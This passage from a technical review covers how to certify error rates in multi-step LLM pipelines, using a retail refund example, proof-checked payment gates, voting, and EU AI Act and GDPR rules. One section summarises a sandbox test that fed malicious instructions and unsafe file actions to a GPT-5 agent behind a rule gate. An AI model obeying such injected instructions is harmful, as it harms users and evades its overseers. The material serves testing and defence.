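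But an agent that writes "the booking says Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has noticed the error and not adopted it. Rodrigues had three models relabel the saved messages, separating wrong facts an agent asserted from wrong facts it attributed to someone else. For asserted errors, the increase disappeared (the estimate was −2.1 points, indistinguishable from zero). Of 50 messages from the other two agents, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave the right destination. Rodrigues withdrew the original claim. No person has yet checked the new labels, and a few other combinations of agents and judges showed some adoption.

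*AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents under twelve kinds of tool fault, is open to the same problem. A model judge flagged the fault as having spread in 52% of runs on average, and the paper treats this figure as an upper bound because the judge may flag too much. In the refund pipeline, the retailer can avoid the ambiguity by comparing fields and verdicts directly, for example by checking whether the delivery date in the record is the inserted one, instead of using a model judge to interpret text.

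### Comparing runs that differ in one thing

Some cases fail with or without the inserted error, and a model may give two different answers to the same prompt, so the tester subtracts the failure rate measured without the error. If 40 of 200 claims get a wrong verdict after the tester changes the date, and 10 do without the change, the change raises the rate of wrong verdicts by 15 percentage points, not 20.

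Canale and Soulis apply this logic in reverse, to test whether a model can find the step that would rescue a failed run. Their agents work in a simulated retail back office, where they pay compensation for late deliveries, handle recalls and record damaged stock. A diagnosing model reads the log of a failed run and chooses one action to replace. The program restores the state just before that action, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent finish the job, five times. It also does this five times with the agent's original action. The score is

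success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the replacement and in one of five after its original action, the score is 60 points. Subtracting the second success rate removes successes that the agent would have had by trying again.

On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Every model failed to repair the same five failures. Making a strong model always intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so that trick, which works on labeled test sets, doesn't work here. The score rewards any successful repair, even one made long after the original mistake. If the extraction step misreads a date, for example, a later action that reopens the customer's message could correct the claim. *CausalFlow* (2026)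 and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) use similar reruns to decide which step caused a failure.

Restoring the earlier state takes more than saving a copy of the data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always agreed with each other. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. Once the researchers saved and restored this position too, every copy matched the original.

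The final result was the same in all 24 states throughout, so comparing outcomes alone would have missed the problem. These tests followed a fixed script without a language model. An exact repeat may be impossible with a hosted model, in which case the tester has to run each version several times and compare the averages.

### Predicting the spread from single agents

An error can enter a pipeline at many points, and testing each one would require many full runs. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REPA, which measures how each agent responds to errors and uses the results to calculate the effect on the whole workflow.

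1. The tester runs the workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with an inserted error.
2. An observer, which is another language model, compares the two runs. For every agent, it scores how much the input changed and how much the output changed, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the source and relevance.
3. For each agent, a regression over many such pairs fits two tables of numbers, or matrices. The matrix A describes how changes in the original text and in earlier agents' outputs carry over into this agent's input. The matrix M describes how a change in the input carries over into the output.
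4. To predict the effect of a new error, the tester measures only the change where the error enters. The program then applies the matrices of each agent in the order of the workflow.

In symbols, each agent has

change in input = A × (changes in what it receives)

change in output = M × (change in input)

Take an invented workflow with two agents, where the first summarizes a customer's message and the second writes a decision with reasons. We follow two scores, factual errors and invented content. The matrices for the agents' responses are

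M₁ = [0.8 0.1; 0.2 0.6] and M₂ = [0.5 0.2; 0.2 0.4]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first row gives the effect on factual errors in the output, and the second the effect on invented content. The second agent also reads a policy that stays the same, so suppose that only half of any change in the summary shows up in its input.

| | Factual errors | Invented content |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the message | 0.50 | 0 |
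| First agent's output | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.10 |
| Second agent's input | 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| Second agent's output | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11 | 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.06 |

The workflow reduces the factual error from 0.50 to 0.11, but also turns part of it into invented content. If the second agent also read the altered message, the error would reach it by two paths, and REPA would add their effects. If the direct path added 0.20 to the factual score of the second agent's input, the final scores would rise to 0.21 and 0.10.

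Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow, on questions that require facts from several documents. They compared it with a direct regression, which uses a single matrix to predict the final change from the initial one and ignores the agents in between. They scored both methods by rank correlation, which measures how well a method orders the test conditions from weakest to strongest spread, with 1 for a perfect order. REPA averaged 0.84 and direct regression 0.47.

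REPA was much better at ordering the conditions than at predicting the size of the change. Its average absolute error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. The same paper introduces ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten areas. On this benchmark, the average error ranged from 0.02 for questions about DNA to 0.49 in the worst area, and the mean rank correlation was 0.81. A developer could use such predictions to decide which workflow to test first, but not to estimate how much damage an error will do.

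The comparison also favors REPA because REPA uses the place where the error enters, while the direct regression fits one matrix to both errors that only one agent saw and errors that every agent saw. Averaged over the six workflows, false information in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while false information given to a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. Some of REPA's advantage may come from knowing where the error entered, and a separate regression for each entry point would be a stronger baseline.

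REPA scores measure changes in content, not the probability of failure, so they can't replace the error rate in a certificate. A final score of 0.11 doesn't mean that 11% of decisions will be wrong. As with counts of changed words, the score can be low when a different date reverses the verdict and high when a completely rewritten explanation leaves it intact. The normal run used as the baseline may also be wrong.

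The observer is another source of error. Its scores agreed well with those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 for changes in factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well for invented content (0.60). In the prediction experiments, the observer's prompt also included information about the inserted error, with an instruction not to treat this information as evidence.

REPA can also help a developer find a broken agent. If an early agent stops working, the agents after it do worse too, and the largest decline may appear far from the cause. The method therefore subtracts the part of each agent's decline that the earlier agents explain:

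unexplained decline = agent's decline − Σ weight × decline of each earlier agent

Suppose the extraction step's performance falls by 0.5 and the policy step's by 0.6. If the policy step's performance normally falls by 90% of any decline in extraction, then extraction explains 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the policy step's decline, and 0.15 is unexplained. The extraction step is the better candidate for repair, although its decline is smaller.

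To test this, Yu and colleagues disabled agents in workflows that used Qwen2.5-14B by replacing their instructions with an order to return a placeholder. Accuracy fell from 32% to 17%, and restoring the original prompt of the one agent that REPA selected raised it to 31%. In a separate test, REPA found the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest change. An agent that returns a placeholder is much easier to spot than one that occasionally misreads a date. REPA also needs a record of the same case from an intact workflow.

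### Uncertainty that a step inherits

A policy step can be completely confident in a verdict that rests on a doubtful record. Suppose a customer's message is ambiguous, and the extraction step reads the date as 3 May half the time and as 13 May the other half. The policy step always refuses when the date is 3 May and always approves when it is 13 May. The pipeline therefore refuses the customer half the time, although the policy step's confidence is 100% on every run.

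Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of a decision into the step's own part and the part it inherits. For two steps, the standard formula from information theory is

H(verdict) = H(verdict | record) + I(verdict; record)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The first term on the right is the verdict's remaining uncertainty once the record is fixed, and the second is how much the verdict depends on which record the step received. In the example, the step's own uncertainty is 0 and it inherits 1 bit. If the policy step instead approved the later date 90% of the time and the earlier one 10% of the time, the total would still be 1 bit, but 0.47 would be the step's own and 0.53 would be inherited.

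An exact calculation would have to follow every possible sequence of decisions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. *UProp* instead samples ten complete runs by default, with ten alternative decisions at each step, and continues each run from one of them. It estimates inherited uncertainty from how much the alternatives at earlier steps differ in wording. This estimate is rough because the final formula doesn't account for whether the next decision would change. If the extraction step alternates between "kettle" and "electric kettle", the estimate goes up even though the verdict stays the same.

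Duan and colleagues tested whether higher uncertainty identifies failed runs. They measured the probability that a failed run has higher uncertainty than a successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Linux operating system tasks, *UProp* averaged 0.771, while the best method that averaged the uncertainty of individual steps reached 0.748. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps lowered the results on the operating system tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points.

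The share of uncertainty inherited from earlier steps grew in later steps and soon exceeded each step's own uncertainty. Some of this growth comes from the method itself, which adds a term for every earlier step. The models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2025 or earlier, and the gain over simple averaging was small even then. Lin and colleagues have since compared agents' forecasts with final outcomes at every stage of a run, and the workshop paper *Lost in Communication* (Emde and colleagues, 2026) examines how uncertainty passes between agents.

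With the default settings, *UProp* would need about 400 model calls for each refund claim, or 800,000 a day. A retailer can get much of the benefit with fewer calls by running the extraction step five times on each message and sending every distinct record to the policy step. If the verdicts differ, the claim goes to a clerk. As with voting, this won't catch a date that the model misreads the same way every time.

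## What can be guaranteed by the program around the model?

The retailer can also treat the model's answer as a proposal and certify the code that decides whether to carry it out. If the payment step proposes an $800 refund for an $80 kettle, code that compares the amount with the invoice will block it. The comparison works the same way with any model, prompt or customer message, so the retailer doesn't need to know how often the model makes this mistake.

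*GenOS* (Priami, 2026) proves a general version of this for programs that generate code, check it and then commit it. If the check accepts only correct results, and no result can bypass it, then every committed result is correct, however badly the model performs. The check may still reject correct results. If the check can wrongly accept a result, the program can guarantee only a limit on the probability of that mistake, and the limit has to cover the whole run, including retries. Suppose a check accepts 5% of wrong proposals, independently each time, and the program asks the model again after every rejection. If the model keeps making wrong proposals, the probability that the check accepts one within ten attempts is about 40%.

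### A certificate for the payment step

Suppose the retailer wants to guarantee that the refunds on an order never add up to more than its invoice. Let p be the invoice amount, r the total refunded so far, and a the refund that the model proposes. The gate pays only if

a > 0 and r + a ≤ p

and then records r + a as the new total. The total starts at 0, which is within p. If it is within p before a payment, the gate's condition keeps it within p afterwards, so it stays within p after any number of payments.

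| Part | Certificate for the payment gate |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | The refunds on an order never exceed its invoice, whatever the model replies |
| Evidence | The proof above, applied to the code that runs |
| Assumption: the invoice record is right, and the model can't change it | Accounting checks; database permissions |
| Assumption: every payment passes through the gate | A review of who and what can use the payment account |
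| Assumption: the gate handles one payment per order at a time | A database lock; tests with simultaneous requests |
| Assumption: the payment provider pays each approved amount once | Daily comparison with the provider's records |
| Not covered | Whether the customer is owed a refund |

The proof applies only if the code satisfies its assumptions. If two requests for $80 arrive together and the gate reads r = 0 for both before recording either payment, the customer gets $160 for an $80 kettle. The proof is still correct, but the code has violated the third assumption.

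This certificate has no error budget or confidence level because it holds for every possible model reply. It remains valid if the retailer changes the model, but not if the retailer introduces a new way to issue payments. The guarantee is weak. If the policy excludes one claim in ten and the average refund is $80, a program that approved all 2,000 claims a day would wrongly pay out $16,000 daily without violating the certificate. Code can't establish from a customer's message whether the kettle arrived broken. The model or a clerk has to judge that, and the retailer needs a test to learn how often the judgment is wrong.

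### Machine-checked proofs and declared assumptions

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies this approach to several common parts of a pipeline. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A trust boundary separates the model from the code that uses its output. The output crosses the boundary as structured data, such as a proposed action with its arguments. The proofs cover what the code does with that data, but not whether the data is true.

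An auditor runs Lean on the certificate and lists everything that the proof assumes. The list matters because Lean lets an author fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder, and the list exposes any placeholder. Koomullil sorts the permitted assumptions into four groups:

- Lean's own basic axioms.
- Standard mathematical results that Lean's library doesn't yet contain in the needed form.
- Cryptographic assumptions, for example that nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint.
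- Assumptions about the judgment of models or people, or about how a model's answers vary.

Further work in mathematics and cryptography can turn the second and third groups into proofs. The fourth group, which contains five assumptions in the published software, will remain.

| Assumption | What could go wrong in the refund pipeline |
|---|---|
| The labels on rewordings are right about which ones keep the meaning | A test treats "3 May" and "13 May" as equivalent |
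| A model correctly judges whether a document supports or contradicts a statement | It misses that the courier's record contradicts the customer |
| A list of statements captures everything in an answer | The list omits the delivery date |
| The stated confidence in a reasoning step isn't too high | The model reports 99% and is right 90% of the time |
| Repeated samples from a model are independent | An earlier answer remains in the prompt |

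For each of these, Koomullil asks for test results on relevant data and a schedule for retesting, such as monthly for judgments about support. The proof therefore depends on the same kind of sampling used to certify an ordinary decision step.

One certificate covers answers based on retrieved documents. A model splits the answer into statements, and a second model scores how far the documents support or contradict each one. The program withholds the answer if the weight of the contradicted statements exceeds a threshold. The Lean proof shows only that the program applies this threshold correctly. In a test on altered questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the system caught every inserted contradiction, with a false-block rate of 6.4%. Those figures depend on the scoring model, whose accuracy the proof does not cover.

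Koomullil also proposes a record to accompany each answer, the Universal Assurance Card, which so far exists only as a specification. A card can carry the verdict "certified" even if the documents both support and contradict some statements, because each user's policy sets the limit on such statements.

### What a gate blocks in practice

In another test, GPT-5 managed files in a sandbox, and a gate checked each proposed action against declared rules about folders, file ages, owners and the number of deletions. GPT-5 ignored nearly all the malicious instructions in a preliminary trial, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The gate blocked 12 of them, short of its 95% target. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 5.

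None of the six missed actions broke a declared rule, and Lean can't detect that a rule is missing. Five were deletions that stayed within the limit of five, so they arguably shouldn't count as unsafe. The sixth moved a recent file, which the rules allowed because they set a minimum age for other actions but not for moves. A retailer could make the same mistake by limiting refunds to the invoice amount but forgetting store credit, so that a customer with an $80 invoice gets $80 in cash and another $80 in credit.

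The gate allowed all six destructive actions that the rules permitted. With so few cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate at which it wrongly blocks permitted actions is 39%. This rate matters because a gate that blocked every payment would also satisfy the invoice guarantee.

### Chaining permitted changes through several steps

Koomullil gives a rule for how far an input can change before the final decision does. Each step has a gain g, the most by which it can multiply a change, and a margin m, the size that an incoming change must stay below for the step's guarantee to hold. The permitted change at the start is the smallest value of

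m_i / (g_1 × g_2 × ... × g_(i−1))

over all steps i. For the first step, this is just its margin.

Suppose a customer paid €150. The program converts the amount at $1.20 per euro, deducts a 10% restocking fee and sends refunds above $200 to a clerk. The refund is $162, which is $38 below the threshold. The conversion multiplies any error in the price by 1.2 and the deduction multiplies it by 0.9, so the price can be off by up to 38/(1.2 × 0.9), or about €35, without the refund exceeding $200. If the extraction step misreads the price by less than that, the program still won't send the claim to the clerk, although the refund will be wrong.

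Lean has checked the proof for two steps but not the paper proof for longer chains, which repeats the same argument and looks straightforward. The larger problem is that nobody knows the gain of a language model call, because the size of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect on the verdict.

For document search, the method measures changes in the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. The margin is the largest shift caused by any of a set of harmless rewordings. A search model whose embeddings shift more under harmless rewording can therefore get a larger margin, even though it is less stable. Embeddings also don't reliably separate harmless changes from important ones. With the better of two search models, every meaning-changing edit moved the embedding farther than every harmless edit for all 64 longer paragraphs, but for only 30% of 209 short questions.

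### Can a model tell which rules code can check?

Code can check whether a claim was made within 30 days of delivery, but deciding whether an item is "in reasonable condition" takes judgment. An agent that must follow other people's rules may have to sort them into these two kinds while it runs. *Not Self-Decidable* tested this sorting with Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. On clear cases, the models agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance for US securities firms, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

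GPT-4o called 41 of these conditions checkable and Llama called 145. On 73 rules for an agent that handles credit, the order reversed, with GPT-4o calling 62 checkable and Llama 48, so a retailer can't simply pick the most cautious model. A more detailed prompt made the models agree more often, but much of the new agreement was wrong. The prompt turned disagreement into a unanimous answer on 71 conditions, and that answer was right for 57.7% of them. Always answering "checkable" would have been right for 74.6%.

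One of the credit rules forbids the agent from recording a customer's consent without receiving it. Code can't verify this by reading the record's consent field, because the agent fills in that field. The paper therefore proposes accepting a check only if it reads fields that the agent can't write, responds when those fields change, and gives the same result when someone rewords the record. These requirements ruled out five of the seven credit rules that all four models had wrongly called checkable, and reduced the share of rules left to code from 56% to 27%.

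Most of these models are old, but a newer reasoning model was even more permissive. It classified 92% of the credit rules that need judgment as checkable. A retailer has an easier task because its refund policy is short and rarely changes. Its staff can sort the rules once and record the result in the certificate.

### Does an agent need three separate layers?

In assume–guarantee reasoning, each part of a system has a guarantee that holds as long as its assumptions do, and one part's guarantee supplies the next part's assumption. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. Its example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring them water if they need it.

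| Layer | Assumes | Promises | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorized person made the request | The plan follows the request, the rules and ethical limits | Rejects a plan to enter during rest hours |
| Operational | The plan meets the user layer's promise | The robot acts only in conditions for which it is certified | Blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Conditions are within the certified range | Movements stay within safe limits, and any violation triggers a correction or a stop | Limits the force of the arm as it hands over the water |

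Each guarantee holds with some probability. The argument for three layers is that the information needed to check safety becomes available at different times. Two runs can have the same plan but differ in whether a room is open, and no check can detect the difference until the robot observes its surroundings. A collision likewise depends on movements that don't exist until the robot starts moving. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified layers either leaves one kind of safety unchecked or rebuilds the three layers inside a single component.

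The point about timing shows only that some checks must happen later than others, because a check can't use information that doesn't exist yet. One component could make all three checks at the right times. Under the paper's definition, it would count as three layers with hidden boundaries, so no single-component design could be a counterexample.

According to the paper, auditors can't measure layers whose boundaries are hidden. However, a single component can log its verdict at each stage, and auditors can measure overall safety by testing whole runs, without separate figures for each layer.

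The argument also requires the first check to finish before the agent observes anything. The refund pipeline can't do this because whether the policy covers a claim depends on the delivery date, which the program has to look up. Looking up a date does no harm, so the policy check only has to come before the payment. The division into three suits a robot, whose movements need constant control, better than a program whose only irreversible action is a single payment.

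Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the combined guarantee with invented success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for three layers. These rates alone imply that the whole system is safe in 77% to 90% of runs. Including the probabilities that two layers fail together gives an upper limit of 83.0%, which the paper wrongly presents as a lower limit. Its exact figure for the same example is 82.6%. A second exact calculation, using each layer's success rate given that the earlier ones succeeded, gives 85.7%. The two exact figures can't both be right, so the assumed rates are inconsistent. Bensalem and colleagues describe the limits as a target for certification and don't consider them ready for use.

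### Five votes and the errors they share

A program can also reduce errors by asking several models and taking the majority answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that splits a task into small actions and runs each one five times, using different models. The system groups equivalent answers and accepts the largest group, or collects up to 13 votes if the first five are split. The authors, who work at Lyzr, which sells agent software, report 3.4 errors per million actions, the target of the manufacturing method Six Sigma.

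If each voter errs independently on 5% of cases, the probability that at least three of five are wrong is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%

Shared errors limit how much majority voting can reduce the error rate. If all the voters are wrong together on 1% of cases, the majority is wrong on at least 1% of cases, however many voters there are and even if their other errors are independent.

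| How the voters' 5% error rates combine | Wrong majority, 5 voters | Wrong majority, 13 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
| One percentage point shared by all | 1.06% | 1.00% |
| Correlation of 0.08, by the paper's formula | 0.51% | 0.40% |
| Correlation of 0.08, worst possible pattern | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| All errors shared | 5% | 5% |

The correlation of 0.08 is the paper's own figure for models from different families. Its formula assumes that a share ρ of cases is fully correlated and the rest independent:

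error of the majority = (1 − ρ) × error with independent voters + ρ × p

Here p is the error rate of one voter. With 13 voters, this gives an error rate of 0.40%, or about 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often three voters are wrong at once. In the worst pattern for five voters, exactly three are wrong on 2.1% of cases and exactly one is wrong on another 18.7%.

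Patel and colleagues conclude that 11 voters could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99 and still meet the Six Sigma standard of 3.4 errors per million. But their own formula gives 5.8 errors per million for 11 voters even when the votes are independent. They derive the error figures in an appendix from the formula for independent votes, which suggests that they calculated the headline result rather than measured it. Certifying 3.4 errors per million at 95% confidence would take about 881,000 checked actions without an error.

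Adding votes only after a split creates another limit. If four or five of the first five voters choose the same wrong answer, the program accepts it at once. With independent errors at a 5% rate, this happens in 30 of every million yes-or-no verdicts. The paper also reports that about 11% of actions needed extra votes, but independent voters with that error rate would give two or more wrong answers among five only 2.3% of the time. Some actions must have been much harder than others, or the program must have put equivalent answers in different groups.

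### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 between errors in repeated runs of one model, which fell to 0.18 at a temperature of 0.7. They don't explain how they measured it, and they used small models such as GPT-4o mini.

Other studies point to more overlap in errors. In the literature screening by Figalová and colleagues, two GPT-5.4 runs both missed 40 of the same eligible articles, compared with about 9 if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors was about 0.68, so a second run adds little protection.

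Models from different companies can make the same errors. Of the 73 credit rules in *Not Self-Decidable*, 24 needed judgment. Claude Opus wrongly called seven of these checkable, and the other three models made the same mistake on all seven. If the models' errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong together on only one or two rules. When all four called a credit rule checkable, they were right 83% of the time, compared with 97% to 99% on the other sets of rules.

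None of these figures covers the newest models, so the retailer has to measure the overlap itself. It can run each candidate model on the same 1,000 marked claims, count the claims that the majority gets wrong, and then certify the vote as a single decision step. Split votes are useful however much the models' errors overlap, because they identify claims to send to a clerk.

### Replacing the model with a rule or a classifier

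Some decisions don't need a language model. Once the program has the delivery date from the courier, it can calculate whether 30 days have passed. The retailer could also train a small classifier on past claims to sort new ones into faulty items, lost parcels and so on. A classifier takes little compute and usually gives the same claim the same label, but it can still be wrong and needs the same kind of test as a language model.

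There is little direct evidence on how replacing a model's decisions with deterministic code affects the final result. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) reviewed 348 studies that replaced a decision component of an agent, and only nine of them made this kind of replacement. Only one of those nine contributed to the 94 comparisons and diagnostic results that the review examined in detail.

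In 33 of the 94 results, researchers ran the changed agent and measured whether it completed its tasks. They reported the uncertainty of the difference in only 14 of these 33, and they changed several parts of the agent at once in 15. The reviewers chose the 94 results for their relevance, so the counts don't describe the whole field.

An invented example shows why changing several parts at once is a problem. The table gives the retailer's final error rate.

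| Source of the delivery date | A model decides | A rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Courier's record | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Introducing the rule and the courier's record together would cut a retailer's error rate from 4.0% to 1.5%, but the other two cells show that nearly all the improvement came from the record. A retailer that saw only the combined result might credit the rule. Zhang and Chang describe a real case in which researchers added a monitor that warned an agent about faults and told it how to recover, and the share of completed workflows rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. Moving the same number of warnings to other points in the run made no detectable difference, but removing the recovery information did, so the detectable improvement came from the advice.

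A component can also improve while the pipeline's final output gets worse. In another study in the review, a new method for selecting data fields raised the selection score from 0.59 to 0.75, but the share of correct final answers fell from 71% to 56%. The retailer should therefore compare final refund decisions as well as the labels or dates that a new component produces.

A component that overrides some of the model's decisions can be judged like a later step in the recovery model, by subtracting the right decisions it spoils from the errors it corrects. Zhang and Chang use the same subtraction. If the policy step errs on 1.2% of claims, and a new rule corrects half of these errors but spoils 1% of the right verdicts, the success rate falls by about 0.4 percentage points. Accurate steps leave few errors to correct, so even a small rate of wrong overrides can outweigh the benefit.

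Priami offers a way to limit how much a replacement can change the final outcome. Suppose a new classifier changes the label probabilities by at most 3 percentage points in total, counting labels with the same meaning as one. If the policy step's verdict probabilities differ by at most 1 point between labels with the same meaning, and later steps add no further difference, the probability of a refund changes by at most 4 points.

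By Priami's formula, it takes about 25,400 runs of each input to estimate the difference between two inputs to within 2 points at 95% confidence when the output is yes or no. The result applies only to the inputs tested. A small difference means only that the new component behaves like the old one, including its mistakes, so the retailer still has to compare both with the reviewers' verdicts.

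## What do laws, standards and commercial certificates require, and how long do they hold?

The EU's AI Act does not limit the error rate of a single decision step, and commercial schemes mostly assess something larger, such as a whole application or the company that runs it. A retailer could hold several certificates and still not know how often its policy step wrongly refuses a refund. The retailer's legal duties depend mainly on what the decision is about.

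### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, and the rest serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm DLA Piper says Annex III covers areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

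Kettle refunds aren't among them. But suppose the retailer also lets customers pay in installments, and uses a model to judge who can afford them. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that systems for evaluating a person's creditworthiness are high-risk, except those for detecting financial fraud, so the credit step would be high-risk. According to the law firm William Fry, draft guidelines from the European Commission treat an entire broad-purpose system as high-risk if one of its functions is. If a single agent both settled refunds and granted credit, its refund decisions would come under the same duties.

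Article 6 of the Act exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. A separate system that copied a customer's income from a payslip into a form might qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and profiling includes predicting their economic situation or reliability, so the credit step can't use it. A company that relies on the exemption must document its reasons in advance and register the system.

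Article 15, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. The provider, the company responsible for the system's design, must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't specify what level is appropriate or which metric to use, so the two models compared earlier, which were equally accurate but made opposite kinds of error, could carry identical declarations.

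The rules on robustness are similarly general. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults within it or its surroundings, and must resist inputs that outsiders design to cause mistakes. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the permitted methods, so a gate that sends unreadable replies to a clerk would help. Only this general duty in Article 15 covers errors that pass from step to step. The article specifically addresses feedback loops only in systems that keep learning after release. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

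Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight has to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, so most systems don't need a person to approve each decision. But for remote biometric identification, two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

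In a separate article, DLA Piper advises companies to record every override and to use patterns of disagreement in their monitoring. But the override rate can be far below the error rate. If overseers review 5% of credit decisions and catch half of the errors they see, they will override only one wrong decision in 40.

### When do the duties begin, and who checks them?

These duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for regulated products is now 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the dates were moved because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess systems.

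A system already in use on the starting date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the retailer launched its credit step in November 2027 and left it unchanged, the high-risk duties wouldn't apply to it. The amended article doesn't specify whether a new model version counts as a significant change. This gives companies a reason to keep an old model longer.

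Few of these systems will need an outside assessor. Under Article 43, providers of systems for credit, hiring, education and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III check their own compliance, a procedure called internal control. In ISO/IEC terms, the result is a declaration, not a certification. The Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses. High-risk systems in regulated products follow the assessment procedure for those products.

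Providers of biometric systems can also use internal control, but only if they have fully applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has designated. The omnibus lists the types of AI for which governments can designate a body. It puts generative AI under one code and "Agentic AI" under another, for emerging technologies that no other code covers. A provider would have to check that its assessor's designation covers its type of AI.

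An outside assessment may not include new tests. Under Annex VII of the Act, quoted by the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026), a notified body carries out tests itself "as appropriate". Under Article 44, the resulting certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and five for products, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the certificate hasn't expired.

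The omnibus also expands the written agreement that the provider of a high-risk system must have with the companies that supply its models and tools. The agreement has to specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Advance notice of model changes would be an obvious term to include, because the provider has to know about a change to retest its system.

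### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explains the rule in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), which sets out three conditions that must all hold:

- There is a decision.
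- It rests solely on automated processing of personal data.
- It has legal effects on the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The Court treats the rule as a prohibition, so the rule applies even if nobody objects. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people ask for a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision. People are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

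SCHUFA is a German company that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that only the lenders made decisions.

The Court disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court held that when a score plays a determining role in granting credit, calculating it is a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

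This matters for any pipeline in which one company acts on a score from another company's step. If the retailer bought credit scores from a vendor and nearly always followed them, the vendor's step could count as the decision. By the same reasoning, adding a clerk at the end who simply follows the score may not take it outside Article 22.

The judgment doesn't say what percentage of decisions must follow the score for it to play a determining role, and the rate of agreement alone is a poor measure. If a score and an independent clerk are each right on 98% of applications and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 96% even though the clerk never looks at the score. The retailer could instead put 100 test applications with scores known to be wrong into the clerk's queue. If the clerk follows the wrong score on 95 of them, the score effectively determines the decision.

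It's less clear whether Article 22 covers the refund pipeline. An $80 refund may be too small to affect someone significantly, but refusing it could still have a legal effect if the contract entitles the customer to the money.

The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a separate package of amendments. Under that package, the rule would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change.

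### What commercial certificates cover

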